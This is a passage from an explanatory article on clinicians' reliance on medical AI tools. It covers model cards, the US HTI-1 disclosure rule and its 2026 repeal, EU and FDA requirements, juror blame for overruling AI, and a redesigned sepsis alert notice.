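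Clinicians may also dislike getting AI advice after they have finished their own reading. The veterinary radiologists who read first found the advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group (p = 0.11). They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they saw a critical finding that it had not flagged, they wanted one 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. A hospital that introduces provisional readings to make clinicians more careful could therefore end up with fewer second opinions when clinicians and the AI disagree.

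An overall accuracy figure can help a hospital choose between these methods, even though a doctor can't use it to tell which results are wrong. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's advice from the start raised accuracy by about 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 4 when it was wrong. If those small differences are real, showing the advice from the start is better on average when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. By the same calculation, explanations would help Khanna and colleagues' students on average if the AI were right more than 44% of the time, while lay people in the skin study would need an AI that is right more than about 62% of the time.

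These break-even points treat a missed cancer and an unneeded scan as equally harmful, so a hospital would have to adjust them for the harm each kind of error does.

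## Model cards, disclosure rules and legal blame

A hospital can make such adjustments only if it knows the tool's error rates on its own patients. A model card, a short document that states a model's purpose, data, performance and limits, is the obvious place to record them. Since January 2025, a US rule has required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users much of the same information about predictive tools. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026, partly because the regulator concluded that clinicians rarely looked at the information.

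### Two model cards

Google introduced model cards so that developers could inform one another, while Sendak and colleagues designed the Model Facts label for clinicians who use the model.

The team had agreed to use its own model, which predicts deaths in hospital, to start palliative care and conversations about the goals of treatment earlier. Somebody then asked whether the model could also help choose patients for intensive care, and that question prompted the design.

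This reminded the team of a pneumonia model that Microsoft researchers described in 2015. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less treatment could have denied asthma patients the care that had kept them alive. A high AUC would not have revealed this danger, since the model could rank patients correctly as long as hospitals kept treating them as before.

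The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of US health systems and technology companies, drafted a longer card, the *Applied Model Card Template* (2024). The table compares it with the Model Facts label.

| | Model Facts label | CHAI's applied model card |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, hospital and version | Name, developer, contact details, release stage and date, version, regulatory approval |
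| How it works | Summary, and how the model calculates its score | Outputs, type of model, input data, development data, steps taken against bias |
| Performance | Validation results, including AUC and positive predictive value | Results on usefulness, fairness and safety, each with an interpretation and a description of the test data |
| Use | Uses and directions | Intended use and workflow, users, patients, uses to avoid |
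| Warnings | When not to use the model | Known risks, known biases, level of clinical risk |
| Background | Links to publications | Funding, maintenance, security, people consulted, trials, reimbursement, patient consent |

The warnings are the most useful part of the Model Facts label for a doctor treating a patient. In their example label for a sepsis model, Sendak and colleagues warn against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or in any setting where nobody has tested it. They also warn against letting it assign treatment automatically.

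CHAI's template is broader but lets the developer choose the performance measures. It has no fixed field for the threshold, sensitivity or predictive value, so a developer could report AUC as the only measure of usefulness. A careful answer in the "interpretation" field would reduce this problem, but a developer with a weak product has little reason to write one.

### Who reads a card, and when

CHAI's template doesn't specify who should read the card. A purchaser comparing products cares most about funding, security and reimbursement. A hospital's AI committee needs the test data and the maintenance plan before the tool goes live, and again after each update. The treating clinician needs to know which patients the tool is for, how often its alerts are right and when to disregard it.

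Sendak and colleagues similarly see regulators' approval summaries and journal articles as documents for people deciding whether to adopt a tool, and their label as a document for people already using it. Each hospital would have its own version of the label with results from its own patients, much as hospitals use local data on resistant bacteria to guide the choice of antibiotics. A committee like the one that oversees medicines would approve both the model and its label.

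Nobody has shown that either card improves clinicians' decisions. Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. It was partly inspired by "drug facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms for patients and, by contrast, had been tested in randomised trials. Sendak and colleagues also left open where the label should appear, and how to inform a doctor who receives a text message without realising that a model triggered it.

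### What clinicians and AI experts want to know

*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives an example of what can happen when users don't know a model's purpose. The Dutch INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in women who have completed curative treatment. Its accuracy for these women doesn't show how accurate it is for women who haven't started treatment. When researchers applied it to decisions about the first treatment, it gave inadequate recommendations.

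For the main part of the study, the researchers interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. They asked what information clinicians should receive, then showed everyone three descriptions of the same model: a Google-style model card, a Model Facts label and a TRIPOD-AI checklist, which sets out what journal articles about prediction models should report.

Most people in both groups wanted clinicians to be able to compare a patient with the people in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on N1 cancers (limited spread to nearby lymph nodes) would suit a patient with N2 cancer. Clinicians also wanted to know which groups the developers had excluded, such as pregnant women.

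They also asked how many patients the model was trained on, as a sign of its quality. That number is a weak guide, because a model trained on a million patients can still fail on patients unlike them. The number of sick patients in the test data matters more for judging a stated sensitivity. If a model flags 27 of 30 sick patients, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

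Some participants wanted performance reported as sensitivity and specificity at the relevant threshold. Several suggested expressing these as false positives and false negatives, which clinicians know from their training. The experts also wanted an uncertainty range with each prediction, so that a doctor could recognise an unusual patient. One expert admitted that developers often push the AUC as high as possible even though it describes the whole population.

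Clinicians also wanted to know when a model was "good enough" to base treatment on. One said they could work out what each measure meant but couldn't immediately tell whether the value was good. A developer can't answer this with one number for every hospital, but a hospital could answer it for a particular use, for example by telling its doctors to act on a positive result only after a second test.

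The two groups differed most over how to stop people from using a model on the wrong patients. AI experts thought the safest solution was software that blocked predictions outside the model's scope. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, and one pointed out that a 72-year-old can be fitter than her age suggests. Her fitness is a good reason not to deny her a treatment because of her age, but a weaker reason to trust a model that nobody has tested on people over 70, since a doctor can see how fit she is but not how the model performs at that age.

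Experts also suggested pop-up warnings, but some clinicians expected colleagues to tire of them or ignore them. Participants preferred a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail on request. They liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the Google-style card least, but wanted the label to include the size and make-up of the training data.

These preferences come from a small group with an interest in AI. Only 8 of the 26 clinicians the researchers invited took part. The three documents also differed in layout, and everyone saw them in the same order, so participants may have been reacting to the presentation as well as the content.

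People who want information about a model may also be unable to use it well. The researchers cite earlier work by Frey and colleagues, in which readers did not understand the performance table on a Model Facts label. Most of the physicians in Hussain and Lam's cancer experiment could not describe how developers had validated a model, even after reading about it.

### The US rule on source attributes

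The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

ONC's 2012 requirements for decision support included showing where the advice came from, for example with a citation (ONC, 2025). ONC later extended this to predictive models in its HTI-1 rule, because it believed the growth of AI called for new requirements.

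Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, counts 31 of these "source attributes". They include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data the developers trained it on, how well it performs and how they will monitor it. Suppliers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), suppliers had until the end of 2024 to make a plain-language description available to users, "via direct display, drill down, or link out". The description therefore did not have to appear beside an alert, and a doctor might have to open a menu to find the model's accuracy. In that case, the figure could affect her reliance, helpfully or harmfully, only when she looked it up.

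### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification programme and revise seven, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. One of the revisions would remove all of what ONC calls the "model card" requirements.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 certification criteria instead of 34, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). But ONC went ahead with its plan for model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removed both the duty to display source attributes and the duty to manage the models' risks. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026,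 with a few provisions following on 1 January.

The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC justified the proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the final rule by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. ONC also held that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal anti-discrimination rules.

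ONC is right that a card can't improve a decision if the clinician never opens it, but rare use during care is weak evidence that the information was worthless. Clinicians may have rarely opened the cards because they were hard to find or badly written, or because one reading was enough. Suppliers also had little time to improve the cards, because ONC published its proposal less than a year after the deadline for providing them.

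Nonalgorithmic reports that most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety, not doctors at the bedside. This is the strongest objection to ONC's evidence, because how often doctors open a card during care doesn't show how often a committee uses it before buying a tool. The committee could also keep the card and later compare the supplier's figures with the tool's performance in its own hospital.

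According to ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the lighter requirements will also benefit hospitals, because developers will have more time for their customers' specific needs and competition will increase. The government estimates the rule's savings at $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the rule's changes, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

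Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, request them again with every update, do their own monitoring of the tools and record how often clinicians overrule the tools. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting the information, while a small hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

Such records can show how often reviewers disagree with an AI tool. In a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. They may have been wrong in some of these cases, but a hospital that found the same pattern with its own tool would have good reason to investigate.

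### European and FDA requirements

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to express it, and any known circumstances that could make the system less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

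This information goes to the "deployer", the organisation or professional that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital using a sepsis model. Article 13 doesn't require an accuracy figure on the doctor's screen or prescribe a measure of accuracy. A provider could report an AUC, but that alone would do little to help anyone interpret a particular result, which is another of the Article's aims.

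The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the date when its obligations would start for high-risk AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals could use their contracts to ask for the information the Act will require before the obligation starts.

In the US, the FDA's role depends on whether a tool counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images generally does. Some other decision-support software is exempt if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, so ending the HTI-1 requirements leaves only federal anti-discrimination rules to cover them.

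In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI devices. It recommends that the labelling describe the model's inputs and outputs, intended users, testing, performance and known limitations. The draft includes a sample model card. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

### Blame for overruling an AI

A stated error rate can also change how other people judge a clinician who disagrees with an AI. Suppose a radiologist dismisses an AI's flag for a brain bleed, the patient turns out to have one, and the patient's lawyer points out in court that the AI had flagged it. The radiologist looks careless if nearly all the AI's flags are right, but she may have had good reason to trust her own reading if half of them are false alarms.

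In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a finding. When the missed finding was a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff. That share was 48.8% among participants who were also told that half of such flags are false.

The figure that helped the radiologist was equivalent to a positive predictive value, since a tool has a positive predictive value of 50% when 50% of its flags are false. The participants could not have worked out how often a flag is wrong from an AUC alone, or from sensitivity and specificity alone.

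A simple calculation shows how this could affect a radiologist's decisions. She is considering a second scan after an AI flag that she doubts. If she weighs both the patient's interests and her own legal risk, she should order it when the chance of a bleed is above this level:

cost of the scan / (harm of a missed bleed + chance of losing in court × cost of losing)

Suppose a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, and losing in court would harm the radiologist as much as the missed bleed harms the patient. With no legal risk, she should order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 10%. If every missed bleed led to a trial, and her chance of losing were the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff, that threshold would fall to 5.8% when participants weren't told the error rate and 6.7% when they were. Disclosing the error rate would therefore move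 her threshold slightly closer to what is best for the patient. The effect would be smaller in practice because most missed findings never reach a court.

These participants were mock jurors, so any effect on clinicians' reliance is an inference. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and a radiologist may not know what a jury would think. The closest evidence from clinicians is Bernstein and colleagues' earlier experiment with saved and deleted AI results. It suggested that radiologists are reluctant to contradict a result on file, but the researchers did not ask them about lawsuits.

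The same mechanism could increase over-reliance on an accurate tool. If jurors were told that only one flag in 20 was false, they would probably judge a radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct flag. Radiologists who expected this might stop overruling the tool even when they had seen something it had missed. Bernstein and colleagues' result is for a tool with 50% false flags, so it doesn't show how strong the pressure to defer to a more accurate tool would be.

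A radiologist also can't cite an error rate in her defence unless somebody has measured it. A hospital would have that figure if it recorded how many of the AI's flags turned out to be false, but not if it had only the supplier's AUC.

### Rewriting an AUC-only notice

The first Epic Sepsis Model is a good candidate for a better notice because the University of Michigan tested it at the hospital's own alert threshold. An AUC-only version, using the supplier's figures, might read:

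> Sepsis alert: high risk. Epic Sepsis Model, AUC 0.76–0.83.

A doctor at Michigan could do more with this:

> Sepsis alert. At this hospital, about 12 of every 100 patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 7 of every 100 patients overall. An alert roughly doubles the odds of sepsis.
>
> Patients without an alert can still have sepsis. About 5 of every 100 did, and the model missed two thirds of all cases.
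>
> Do not start or withhold treatment because of this result alone.
>
> Epic Sepsis Model, version 1. Tested here on 38,455 hospital stays, results published in 2021. Details and problem reports: [link]

All the figures come from the Michigan test or are calculated from its results. The doubling of the odds applies when a doctor already suspects sepsis. If she put her patient's chance of sepsis at 30% before the alert, it would be about 45% afterward, not 12%.

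The linked page would give the definition of sepsis, describe the patients included in the test, and state the alert threshold and the date of the next review. It would also give the AUC, which the hospital's committee could use to compare this model with others.

Experiments support some of these changes more than others.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Move the AUC off the alert | No direct test. Adding an AUC and other details made no significant difference to the physicians whom Kim and colleagues tested |
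| State how many alerts in 100 are right | Indirect. Lay workers relied less on a model described as 50% accurate when they also read "5 out of 10 times", and a rate of false flags changed mock jurors' verdicts |
| Explain alerts and missing alerts separately | Indirect. Danish physicians with only sensitivity and specificity treated an AI's positive and negative results as equally informative |
| State how far an alert changes the odds | Untested |
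| Warn against acting on the result alone | Untested in this form. Sendak and colleagues recommend a similar warning |
| Give the hospital's own figures and the version | Good evidence that accuracy varies between hospitals and versions, but no test of whether stating this improves decisions |
| Put the details behind a link | The Dutch interviewees preferred it, but ONC's account suggests that few clinicians would open it |

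The notice omits a seemingly sensible warning that the score may partly reflect antibiotics or tests the doctor has already ordered. Huang and colleagues gave Danish physicians a similar reminder about overlapping evidence, and it made no measurable difference to their estimates. The hospital could instead switch off the alert for patients whose doctors have already ordered sepsis treatment. It would then have to recalculate the "12 of every 100" figure, which would probably fall, since Kamran and colleagues found that a sepsis model's alerts were right less often before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.
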